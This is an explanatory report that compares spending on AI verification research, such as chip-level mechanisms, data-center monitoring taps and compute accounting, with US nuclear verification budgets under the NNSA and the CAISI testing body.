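# Who Pays for AI Verification Research, Compared with Nuclear Verification Programs

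## What AI verification research is and how to count spending on it

AI verification is the set of methods one party uses to check another's claims about developing or using artificial intelligence (AI) without having to trust that party. The parties could be rival states under a treaty or competing companies under a pact. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call the party trying to show that it is keeping the rules the prover, and the party assessing the evidence the verifier. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both. States can do some verification without the other side's help, through satellite images and espionage, but Harack and colleagues expect limited results because an outsider can rarely learn in any detail what a data center is computing. Research therefore tends to focus on cooperative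 methods, in which the prover admits instruments or inspectors while trying to reveal only the agreed facts.

Most verification proposals start from computing hardware ("compute"), because data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, while frontier AI needs large numbers of specialized chips. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The field is small and new. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Days later, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress think tank, put the number of people working on technical AI verification worldwide at barely 50, "by some optimistic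 measures".

### What a verifier needs to establish

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by Amodo, an engineering company that builds verification prototypes, gives examples of what a government might want to verify. It might want proof that a set of chips is doing only inference (running a finished model) and no training (making a new one), that the model in use is the same one that passed certain tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data.

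*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the structure that all of these share. The verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the prover says they are and comply with the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared uses, both in known data centers and in hidden ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how "compute accounting" would work for a ban on training runs above a certain size. A data center's operator keeps a register of what its chips did and when. The verifier checks entries in the register, then assesses whether the remaining unverified chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. If they would not, the operator has shown that the data center did not carry one out.

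The case leaves out chips the verifier does not know exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 high-end chips) but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on watching declared facilities than on finding hidden ones.

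How much doubt a verifier can accept is a political choice, and it affects how good the tools have to be. In the 1963 test-ban negotiations, described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026), the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither number was derived from seismology.

### The families of tools

Some verification mechanisms in chips already exist. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, protects data while the chip is processing it and lets the chip issue a signed statement about the code it is running. To check a chip's location, servers in known places send it signals and time the replies; a fast reply means the chip cannot be far away. Under offline licensing, a chip slows down unless it holds a current license. Baker and colleagues consider on-chip features the most transparent option in principle,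 but the verifier may have no reason to trust the chip's supplier, and operators might have to replace insecure chips.

**Monitoring devices attached to data centers** sit outside the chip, so engineers could add some of them to hardware already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data center. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, while the prover keeps the original data and must produce it if challenged. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts.

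Simpler devices could make coarser checks. Training tends to draw power in large synchronized peaks and inference more evenly, so a power meter might tell them apart, although Fist and colleagues leave open whether that would still work if an operator disguised one as the other. Scher and Thiergart favor a cap on bandwidth. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other, but their connection to the outside would have only enough bandwidth for a model's text output, and too little for the data that chips must share in a large distributed training run.

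**Re-running a sample of computations.** A stored fingerprint proves little until someone tests it. The verifier picks records at random, the prover supplies the originals, and a secure facility repeats the computation to see whether the results match. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will catch at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks would expose misreporting in one record per thousand with 96% confidence, however much traffic the data center handles. The method is difficult because the same AI computation can give slightly different results when repeated, and because both sides must accept the facility that repeats it.

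**Inspections and personnel-based methods.** Inspectors can count chips and install cameras, employees can report violations or be interviewed, and intelligence agencies can use their existing methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking limits on research itself, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues note that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

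The last family makes it harder to estimate what AI verification ought to cost. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centers can often stand in for technology that is not ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and argues that a slowdown does not require privacy-preserving tools able to withstand a hostile state. If that is right, a first agreement would need less research money, more inspectors, and governments willing to let foreigners into their data centers. There is also no accepted cost estimate for the high-technology route. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for hardware mechanisms that states could use on each other, and these ranged from tens of millions of dollars to the view that such mechanisms are impossible.

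### Three ways of counting

Because these tools vary so much, a spending total for "AI verification research" depends heavily on what it includes. Using three nested counts makes the choice of what to include explicit.

The **narrow count** includes only tools meant for agreements between parties that distrust each other. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) assumes that the prover and verifier are both states with the best hacking abilities in the world, so he thinks it unlikely that anyone would trust commercial vendors to hold off foreign governments, or even the vendors' own. Ordinary confidential computing depends on that trust, so the narrow count excludes it, although most surveys of verification tools include it.

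The **middle count** adds such general hardware security, including confidential computing and chip location. This spending often serves both general security and the verification of international agreements. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification* (2025) presents hardware verification as a way to protect intellectual property and export chips more widely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats export enforcement as a chance to test mechanisms that could later support international agreements. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether spending belongs in the narrow or the middle count. For example, the *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, covers treaty verification and chip location in one pool of funding.

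The **wide count** adds spending on model evaluation and AI safety institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their work is relevant because a verifier who knows which model is running still has to know whether it is dangerous. But an evaluation alone cannot show that the model a company submitted for testing is the one it later deployed.

The word "verification" doesn't reliably show which count, if any, a project belongs in. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies and belongs in the wide count. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026) describes "independent verification organizations", licensed private assessors that work to safety standards set by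 a government. They also belong in the wide count. Ammann (2026) describes a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software is correct. A keyword search of grant records would find this program, but it falls outside all three counts.

The choice of what to count changes the total a great deal. Tom Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimates that the world has so far spent less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5–10 million, on technical verification research aimed at international coordination. Milton runs Amodo and admits to "talking our own book", so he has some interest in the field looking neglected, but he is also one of the few people placed to know. Adding UK AISI to this narrow count raises the total to about £81 million, more than four-fifths of which is the £66 million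 that the country's science and technology ministry, DSIT (2025), planned for the institute in the 2025/26 financial year alone.

### Why the sums do not add up

The £81 million total adds one year's planned budget to an estimate of all past spending, so it is useful only as a warning against adding unlike figures. Most published figures in this area are just as hard to combine.

| Sum | What kind of figure it is | Period | Count | Source |
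|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £15m | Estimate of past spending, worldwide | All years to August 2026 | Narrow | Milton |
| $2m–$10m | Awards a funder expects to make | One call | Narrow and middle, mixed | Longview Philanthropy |
| £66m | Planned budget of UK AISI | One year | Wide | DSIT |
| £240m | Planned budget of UK AISI | Four years | Wide | DSIT |
| At least $84m | Think tank's recommended budget for the US testing body, CAISI | Each year | Wide | Fist and colleagues |
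| $1.5bn | Allocation to a US science program, X-Labs, open to many fields | Ten years | None, unless verification projects win awards | Fist and colleagues |

In the United States, an administration requests a sum of public money, Congress enacts a different one, and agencies then spend it, sometimes over several years. The $84 million that Fist and colleagues want for CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a recommendation that comes before any of those stages. Similarly, a foundation that expects to award up to $10 million may pay out less, and only its later grant records can show how much it paid.

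Announcements also tend to give the largest available number. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reported in June that £240 million would go to UK AISI. DSIT's table, published that October, shows the same £240 million spread over four years at £60 million a year, which is £6 million less than the institute's 2025/26 budget. Someone who collected both figures could easily count the money twice and mistake a small cut for an expansion. DSIT cautions that its plans are a guide and may not match its final spending.

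In-kind support causes a different problem because it leaves little trace in grant records. Verification researchers need real AI hardware to build on and to break. Fist and colleagues estimate that a state-of-the-art server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. A company that lends a rack for six months may help a project more than a cash grant would. Its accountants could value the loan at the purchase price, at the market rent or at nothing, so in-kind support needs its own line in the count, with the valuation method stated.

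Spending on research also needs to be separated from spending on operations. Designing a network tap is research, but installing taps in hundreds of data centers and paying people to respond to the alarms would be operations, and could cost far more. Official labels do not always separate the two. UK AISI's funding is listed in a table of research and development plans, but a footnote describes it as funding "to maintain current operations". Nuclear verification budgets need the same separation because they cover inspectors as well as laboratories. A fair comparison should use annual figures from the same stage, keep research separate from operations, and state which count is being used.

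### Funder, performer and owner

Counting the same money twice can also inflate the total. If a foundation gives a company £1 million to build a prototype, the sum appears in both the foundation's grants and the company's income. Recording each payment only under the funder, who pays for the research, and not under the performer, who carries it out, avoids this. Baker and colleagues name government AI institutes, philanthropists and the US defense research agency DARPA as possible funders. The performers include universities, nonprofits and small companies.

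One project can involve organizations in several roles. The start-up Lucid Computing, a performer, runs a testbed of server racks on which specialists try to defeat verification mechanisms. These specialists form a "red team" that has authority over the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. According to Amodo, a government pays for the red team. Adding the red team's budget to Lucid's spending would be correct if the two are separate, but would count the same money twice if one passes through the other.

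Neither role carries a duty to deliver a working system. That duty belongs to an owner, an organization with a mandate to ensure that the work produces usable tools. An owner would decide which claims matter most, set dates, and notice when no one is working on a necessary component. Fist and colleagues find that no organization currently has a mandate to ensure that AI verification technologies can be deployed if governments need them soon. Amodo's engineers are building network taps and testing memory wipes while asking companies and governments which claims they most want checked.

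## What governments spend on nuclear verification

In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, is responsible for nuclear verification. It maintains the country's nuclear warheads and also pays for research into detecting and checking other countries' nuclear activities. The NNSA has to justify its budget to Congress line by line every year, so spending on nuclear verification is much better documented than spending on AI verification.

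The total budget of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) can be a misleading guide to its verification spending, because most of the money is for weapons. The Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $32.8 billion for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. Of that, $27.4 billion is for weapons. A separate account, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, would receive $2.39 billion for work against the spread of nuclear weapons and against nuclear terrorism.

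That $2.39 billion would still be far too high a figure for verification. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows that about $1.36 billion of it, or 57%, has other purposes. Counterterrorism and emergency response take $686 million. Another $391 million goes to securing radioactive material and stopping smugglers. As part of that work, the agency plans to get rid of 700 unwanted radioactive sources in 2027, 600 of them in the United States. Removing, converting or disposing of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium costs $266 million, and $14 million goes toward the pensions of former University of California employees at two weapons laboratories.

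The verification work sits in the two programs that remain, Nonproliferation and Arms Control, and research and development.

| Line ($ millions) | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonproliferation and Arms Control** | **227.0** | **212.0** | **214.5** |
| Monitoring and Verification | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |
| Civil Nuclear Cooperation | 67.1 | 60.6 | 61.4 |
| Securing the Industrial Supply Chain | 41.7 | 48.6 | 49.2 |
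| **Nonproliferation research and development** | **777.9** | **808.8** | **819.0** |
| Proliferation Detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 |
| Nuclear Detonation Detection | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 |
| Forensics | 37.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Nonproliferation Stewardship Program | 124.9 | 162.0 | 174.4 |

Money in this account stays available until the agency has used it, so spending in a given year can differ from these sums.

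### What the lines buy

The Monitoring and Verification budget line of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the closest to what most people mean by nuclear verification. Part of it supports the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. NNSA develops measurement tools and methods for these checks, known as safeguards. It has also built a uranium enrichment platform, called Project Carousel, where it plans to test new safeguards techniques in 2027. The same budget line pays for help in determining what remains of Iran's nuclear program after the fighting there.

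Besides safeguards, the budget line covers monitoring of warheads, the plants that make material for them, and chemical weapons. It also pays to keep specialists ready to negotiate and carry out any future arms control agreements with Russia, China "or others".

The other two lines in Nonproliferation and Arms Control have less to do with verification. Civil Nuclear Cooperation helps American companies sell reactors abroad and supports negotiations for the agreements those sales require. It also includes some safeguards work, such as helping designers build reactors that inspectors can easily monitor. Securing the Industrial Supply Chain is mostly about export controls. NNSA's experts review roughly 10,000 export license applications a year.

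The Proliferation Detection budget line funds research on how to find and understand foreign weapons programs. Researchers look for signs that a country is producing nuclear material, and they study how to track warheads through assembly, transport, storage and dismantlement. The line also pays for field experiments and national testbeds where teams try out new sensors.

Under Nuclear Detonation Detection, NNSA's laboratories build satellite instruments that detect nuclear explosions. They also study the seismic waves and radioactive traces that underground tests give off, including small tests that a country tries to hide. The requested increase of $9.4 million would speed up work on detecting small, hidden tests. A good part of this research budget line is manufacturing, since the agency produces satellite instruments for the US Space Force on a negotiated schedule and then helps to install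 and test them. The budget does not separate the manufacturing from the research, which makes it hard to compare with spending on AI verification, where hardly anyone is yet building equipment for routine use.

Forensics, the smallest of the research lines, develops methods for working out where seized nuclear material, or a device that has exploded, came from.

The Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, which aims to preserve nuclear knowledge, has grown fastest, with a request 40% above its 2025 level. The Department of Energy says the American weapons program and fuel industry have shrunk so much since the Cold War that few laboratory staff now have hands-on experience enriching uranium or developing weapons. People who have never run an enrichment plant will find it harder to recognize a hidden one. The program therefore builds small working versions of the relevant processes and trains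 staff on them. It is also trying to record what experienced staff know about uranium conversion, a step in processing uranium for enrichment or other uses, before that expertise is lost.

### How much of the money serves agreements

The budget has no line for "treaties", and its descriptions of the research suggest that supporting agreements is a secondary purpose of much of it. Proliferation Detection is meant to give the United States its own means of monitoring foreign weapons development "irrespective of treaties or agreements". For 2027, the Department of Energy also says that its work on monitoring foreign stockpiles will support warfighting and intelligence.

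The Department of Energy's wording has shifted slightly away from treaties. Its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* described the satellite instruments, in a list of priorities, as supporting "treaty monitoring and military missions". The 2027 document changes this to "monitoring and military missions". The 2026 document also tied new research on monitoring in space to the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, while the 2027 document refers instead to "emerging challenges in the space environment". This may be only editing, because the 2027 document still lists test-treaty monitoring as one purpose of the explosion sensors.

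At least some of this work belongs in a count of verification spending. A seismometer can detect a secret nuclear test whether or not a treaty forbids it, and a government that can detect cheating by itself takes less risk in signing an agreement. But the budget also covers intelligence work on countries that have accepted no verifiable limits. Nobody outside the agency can say how the money is split between the two, and there may be no meaningful split, since one sensor can do both jobs.

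Spending within Monitoring and Verification is clearer in the older budget documents, which used different headings. Through the 2026 request, Nonproliferation and Arms Control had a separate line for Nuclear Verification, covering warheads, fissile material production and chemical weapons. It received $73.6 million in 2024 and $70.8 million in 2025, and the agency requested $65.2 million for 2026. Safeguards had their own line, at $94.2 million in 2025. The 2027 document combines these lines under new headings and gives no separate sums for them.

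Both documents cover fiscal 2025, so comparing them shows roughly how the budget lines were rearranged. The old and new headings each total $227.0 million for that year, and the export control line stayed at $41.7 million. The new Monitoring and Verification line repeats the old Nuclear Verification description almost word for word. If all $70.8 million from the old line moved to the new one, the other $47 million or so of the new line's $118.1 million must be mostly safeguards work, and the rest of the safeguards money must have gone to Civil Nuclear Cooperation.

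On that reading, about 60% of Monitoring and Verification is for arms control and 40% is for safeguards. Applying the same proportions to the 2027 request gives an estimate of about $62 million for arms control verification, which could be off by several million dollars in either direction. Either way, only a small share of the agency's $32.8 billion budget goes directly to the problem of two nuclear powers checking each other's warheads.

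Safeguards also support agreements, because countries accept IAEA inspections under treaties. Nearly all of Monitoring and Verification therefore supports agreements of some kind. The main exceptions are help with export enforcement against hostile countries and some of the work on Iran, which the Department of Energy says includes monitoring the effects of two US military operations.

### Three nuclear totals

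No single figure can represent spending on nuclear verification, for much the same reason that none can represent spending on AI verification. Three totals, each including the one before, cover the reasonable ways to define it.

| Total ($ millions) | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and Verification alone | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |
| The same plus Proliferation Detection and Nuclear Detonation Detection | 733.3 | 711.8 | 718.6 |
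| All of Nonproliferation and Arms Control plus all nonproliferation research | 1,004.9 | 1,020.8 | 1,033.5 |

The smallest total is the fairest match for the narrow count of AI verification. But it combines research with operations such as training and support for the IAEA, and it leaves out long-term work on sensors that a future treaty would depend on.

The middle total corrects the omission, but it also includes satellite manufacturing and a good deal of intelligence work. It is the better figure for the broader question of how much the United States spends to be able to find out about other countries' nuclear activities, with or without their cooperation.

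The largest total is too broad a measure of verification spending because it includes reactor exports, license reviews and forensics. Its main merit is that it also includes the Stewardship Program. Verification depends on people who understand the technology they are checking, and a total that omits the cost of keeping them understates what verification costs.

All three figures cover only U.S. government spending. Member states also fund the IAEA's safeguards budget and the organization preparing to implement the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions. Those budgets pay largely for operations, so they should be listed separately from the American totals.

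### What Congress has done with the request

For 2026, NNSA requested $746.7 million for nonproliferation research, a cut of 4%, but Congress provided $808.8 million. Within that total, Proliferation Detection received about $31 million more than requested. Nonproliferation and Arms Control received $9 million less than requested. The president signed the 2026 spending law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

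Congressional committees have disagreed over the 2027 nonproliferation budget. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) follows the request up to July 14. The House and Senate armed services committees supported the full $2.39 billion requested for the nonproliferation account, but their bills authorize spending without providing the money. The House Appropriations Committee, whose bill would provide it, proposed $2.08 billion, which is $305 million (13%) below the request. The committee's Democrats, who say the cut would leave Americans more exposed to nuclear threats, put it at 12% because they compare the proposal with the 2026 level.

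The committee said it wanted to make other countries less dependent on American help and to refocus the program that secures nuclear material abroad. None of the three totals includes that program. But the bill would cut many parts of the account, so the verification budget lines might be cut too.

The bill was also some way from becoming law. In May, *House Energy-Water bill backs nuclear and AI, cuts renewables* (Picon, 2026) described it as the House Republicans' opening proposal in months of negotiations. At the start of July, the full House had not set a date to consider it, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Plenty of nuclear amendments proposed for House 2027 energy & water bill* (2026). By mid-July, the Senate Appropriations Committee had not produced its own version.

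The final 2027 budget will make little difference to the comparison with AI. Each of the three totals requested for 2027 is about 1% above what Congress enacted for 2026. If the House committee's 12% cut fell evenly on every budget line, the largest total would still be around $900 million.

### Who does the work

Most of the money goes to national laboratories, which the government owns and contractors run. The budget breaks down each program by site, and five laboratories would receive 70% of the largest total in 2027.

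| Site (2027 request, $ millions) | Nonproliferation and Arms Control | Research | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 41.6 | 158.6 | 200.2 |
| Sandia | 24.4 | 136.7 | 161.1 |
| Lawrence Livermore | 34.8 | 105.4 | 140.2 |
| Oak Ridge | 25.1 | 109.6 | 134.7 |
| Pacific Northwest | 24.9 | 62.2 | 87.1 |
| All other sites and headquarters | 63.7 | 246.5 | 310.2 |

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, would receive just under half of the total. Los Alamos and Sandia alone would get about two-thirds of the money for detecting nuclear explosions. This arrangement is useful because warhead designers are best able to judge whether a measurement proves that an object is a warhead, and whether it reveals how the warhead works, and they work for the same agency that pays for the verification research. AI verification has no equivalent,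 because the people who know most about frontier AI chips and models work for private companies.

Contractors employ about 60,000 people across NNSA's sites, according to the Department of Energy. Most of them do not work on verification, and the budget does not list how many do. But a verification project at Los Alamos can borrow a plutonium chemist or a machine shop that the weapons budget already pays for. The three totals leave out most of that support, so they probably understate what nuclear verification would cost an organization starting from nothing.

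Equipment takes a noticeable share of the money. The research program plans to spend $110.5 million on major equipment in 2027, up from $83.9 million in 2026. That includes $25 million for a classified supercomputer at Oak Ridge that researchers will use to model uranium enrichment.

Four consortia link universities with the national laboratories. Proliferation Detection funds three of them, and the forensics line funds the fourth, which is due for a new award in 2027. The consortia do basic research, but the Department of Energy values them equally as a source of recruits. The research program also set aside a modest $13.8 million for small-business research in 2025, according to the department.

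The most relevant site for warhead verification is the Pantex Plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons. NNSA is refurbishing a building there, the Pantex Monitoring and Verification Test Facility, so that teams can test and rehearse ways to monitor warheads under future treaties. The facility is the nuclear counterpart of an AI verification testbed, with the advantage of being at a plant that handles actual weapons. The agency listed completing the refurbishment as a goal for 2026 and lists it again for 2027. Pantex would receive $9.8 million from Nonproliferation and Arms Control in 2027, after $12.9 million in 2025 and $9.7 million in 2026. The budget does not show how much of that is for the test facility.

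Congress funds this research, NNSA owns it, and the laboratories do most of it. Part of NNSA's job is to maintain the technical ability to negotiate and carry out arms control agreements, even when none is expected. When a project succeeds, the research program either passes the result to a user for further development or hands it to the organization that will operate it. The explosion sensors, for example, go to the Space Force, which has satellites to carry them.

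NNSA also plans several years ahead. It expects its request for Monitoring and Verification to rise from $108.6 million in 2028 to $115.2 million in 2031, and its request for the research program to rise from $835 million to $887 million over the same period. Congress has not promised this money, but the plans give a laboratory that is considering hiring a young physicist some reason to think the work will still exist in five years.

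### Where AI appears in the budget

AI comes up often in NNSA's plans for 2027, in three kinds of work.

The use of AI as a detection tool falls mostly under the research program. The goal in Proliferation Detection is to train AI models on the large amounts of data from NNSA's research so that they can pick out early signs of a weapons program. Researchers in Nuclear Detonation Detection want models that quickly identify and interpret suspicious events. This work uses AI for nuclear verification and its funding is already included in the nuclear totals, so it would be wrong to count that money as spending on AI verification.

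Export controls are closer to AI verification. Under Securing the Industrial Supply Chain, the agency wants laboratories to have more equipment and staff for developing controls on semiconductors and the machines that make them. Its stated aim is to protect American AI and other new technologies from competitors. This knowledge could help a future AI verifier, who would need to know which chips matter and how they reach their buyers. The budget describes deciding what may be exported and catching illegal shipments, but it does not mention checking where a chip is after the sale or what it is computing.

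The third kind of work is testing what AI models know about nuclear weapons. It falls under Nuclear Threat Science, a counterterrorism budget line outside the three totals. Nikitin (2024) reports in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* that NNSA's 2025 request sought more money for "red teaming" a wide range of AI systems, which means trying to draw dangerous capabilities out of them. For 2027, NNSA wants experts who can evaluate frontier models at the appropriate level of secrecy, since only people with access to classified designs can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

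Nuclear Threat Science would grow by 35%, from $148.0 million to $200.1 million. The increase covers AI work as well as experiments on nuclear materials, assessments of foreign weapons and reviews of new reactors, but the Department of Energy does not specify how much is for AI. The AI share belongs in the wide count of AI verification, along with the work of the AI safety institutes.

No line in NNSA's nonproliferation budget pays for methods of verifying an agreement about AI. The Department of Energy's largest new AI proposal outside that budget, a $1.2 billion office for AI and quantum technology, wouldn't either. The Congressional Research Service says the office would oversee a platform linking supercomputers, laboratories and data for scientific research. The House Appropriations Committee left out the transfer of funds that was to pay for the office.

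The same committee encouraged NNSA to make it a priority to pass on nuclear laboratories' long experience with tamper-resistant hardware to commercial makers of AI hardware. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee proposed doing this through partnerships with companies, cooperative research agreements and prize-style competitions. This bears directly on AI verification, because a chip or monitoring device that a hostile state cannot secretly alter is one of the hardest things a verifier would need. So far, the committee has only encouraged this work and has not given it a budget or a deadline.

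## What governments spend on AI verification

In the United States, the public budget closest to AI verification belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISI's budget is small, and nearly all of it pays for model testing, which belongs in the wide count.

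### CAISI's budget in 2026

Two figures for fiscal 2026, $15 million and $55 million, are easy to confuse. The $55 million comes from the explanatory statement accompanying the 2026 spending bill, in which Congress told agencies how to divide their money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. The $55 million covers all of NIST's AI work. House members read it the same way in an April letter requesting more money, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give CAISI less without violating the instruction.

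The $15 million is the Institute for Progress's estimate of what CAISI had available for the year. It combines the $10 million with about $5 million from a separate loan by the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. The loan totaled $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026. It predates CAISI's current name and had a narrower purpose, mainly evaluating models and helping agencies adopt AI safely. Since the loan covers only those two years, CAISI can't count on having $15 million again.

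NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly different numbers, with $56.0 million for all AI work in 2026 and an existing base of $11 million for CAISI. NIST does not explain why the CAISI figure is $11 million rather than $10 million. The difference may be an inflation adjustment, because the AI budget as a whole gets $0.9 million for rising costs in 2027, and adding that to $10 million gives $10.9 million.

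NIST's spending in a year can also differ from what Congress provides. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51.0 million in new money for AI but committed only $38.2 million. For 2026 it expected to commit $70.0 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, which suggests that it carried the unused money forward. Congress wanted agencies' spending plans within 45 days of the 2026 bill becoming law. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST's plan was still under review in the executive branch on June 16, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left.

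### What the money buys

For 2027, the administration asked for another $16.1 million for CAISI, which would bring its budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, which are also meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST measures the program's output in published test reports. It expects to produce eight in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029 with the increase, compared with four, rising to five, without it.

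The 34 posts NIST lists for creation would include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. None of the job titles mentions chips or hardware, although a research engineer could work on either. About $5.1 million of the increase would go to salaries and benefits. Only $3.8 million would go to research contracts and grants, so little could reach a university or start-up building verification tools, even if NIST wanted to fund one.

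NIST also says the money would help it "verify and validate AI systems". It uses "verify" in the ordinary engineering sense of checking that a system works as intended. Nothing in NIST's description of the $27 million falls under the narrow count.

CAISI's analysis of leading Chinese models has some bearing on agreements between rivals, because a government deciding whether to accept limits on AI would want to know how advanced its rival's AI is. CAISI doesn't need Chinese permission to test models that developers have released for anyone to download. But these tests show only what a released model can do, and give little idea of what its developer is training next.

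### Grants for chip security

The clearest proposal to spend federal money on verification hardware came from the House Appropriations Committee (2026). In its May report on the 2027 spending bill, the committee recommended up to $15 million for CAISI and told NIST to use part of it for grants on "hardware security and secure location verification for AI chips". NIST would then publish voluntary standards based on the results.

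The grants would fall under the middle count. A reliable way to locate chips would help an inspector check that a country's declared chips are where it says they are, though it would not show what they are computing. Stronger hardware security could be more useful if the grants went to devices that a hostile owner could not tamper with, rather than to chips that protect their owner's secrets, but the committee did not specify which kind they funded.

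It set no amount for the grants either. If CAISI kept its existing $11 million of work, the ceiling would leave at most $4 million for both the grants and any growth in testing. The committee recommended $1.0 billion for the NIST account that funds CAISI, compared with the administration's request of $729 million.

Another bill could make the grants matter more in practice. The Chip Security Act would require location verification for AI chips to prevent smuggling, according to the Institute for Progress's August 2026 report on automated AI research. Chipmakers would then need a compliant method and would presumably bear much of the cost. Without such a law, companies could ignore NIST's voluntary standards.

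### What Congress has still to decide

Six weeks into fiscal year 2027, Congress had not settled CAISI's budget for the year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of its bill on November 12.

CAISI's legal position was also unsettled. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its mission in 2025. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but would not itself provide the money.

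The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, lists 17 functions for CAISI. The center would assess AI systems using public information or what companies volunteer, work with allies on testbeds, and examine weaknesses in the chip supply chain. The list does not include checking whether another country is keeping an agreement, and the bill gives the center no new enforcement powers.

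One clause in the bill could hinder joint work on verification by barring any entity under the control or influence of certain foreign governments, including China's, from using CAISI's resources. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American monitoring device unless their own engineers had taken one apart, and a CAISI testbed would be a natural place for that. The clause is presumably meant to protect American technology. Congress could add an exception for work on an agreement, but the bill's section on CAISI does not contain one.

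### Proposals for a larger center

The Institute for Progress has estimated the cost of CAISI carrying out the tasks the administration gave it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan. A limited center that ran basic evaluations and set baseline standards would need $26 million a year, close to the 2027 request. A center able to do everything in the plan would need $84 million.

The larger figure is based on the 184 staff the institute recommends, at about $351,000 each. That cost per person is a top civil-service salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other expenses. Staff costs come to $64.7 million, and adding 10% for overhead brings the sum to $71.1 million. Contracts and grants add 10% of that sum and computing adds 8% of it, for a total of $83.9 million.

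So even the $84 million center would have only about $7 million a year for outside contracts and grants, and less than $6 million for computing. Two rack-scale AI systems could use up the computing money. The $84 million also includes no verification program, since the Institute for Progress based it on the Action Plan's work on expertise, evaluations, monitoring and standards. In its August report, the institute calls $84 million a minimum and proposes a separate consortium for verification, though it suggests that CAISI should be able to pay AI companies to put verification technologies into use. It also cites a recommendation of $50–100 million a year for CAISI from another think tank, the America First Policy Institute.

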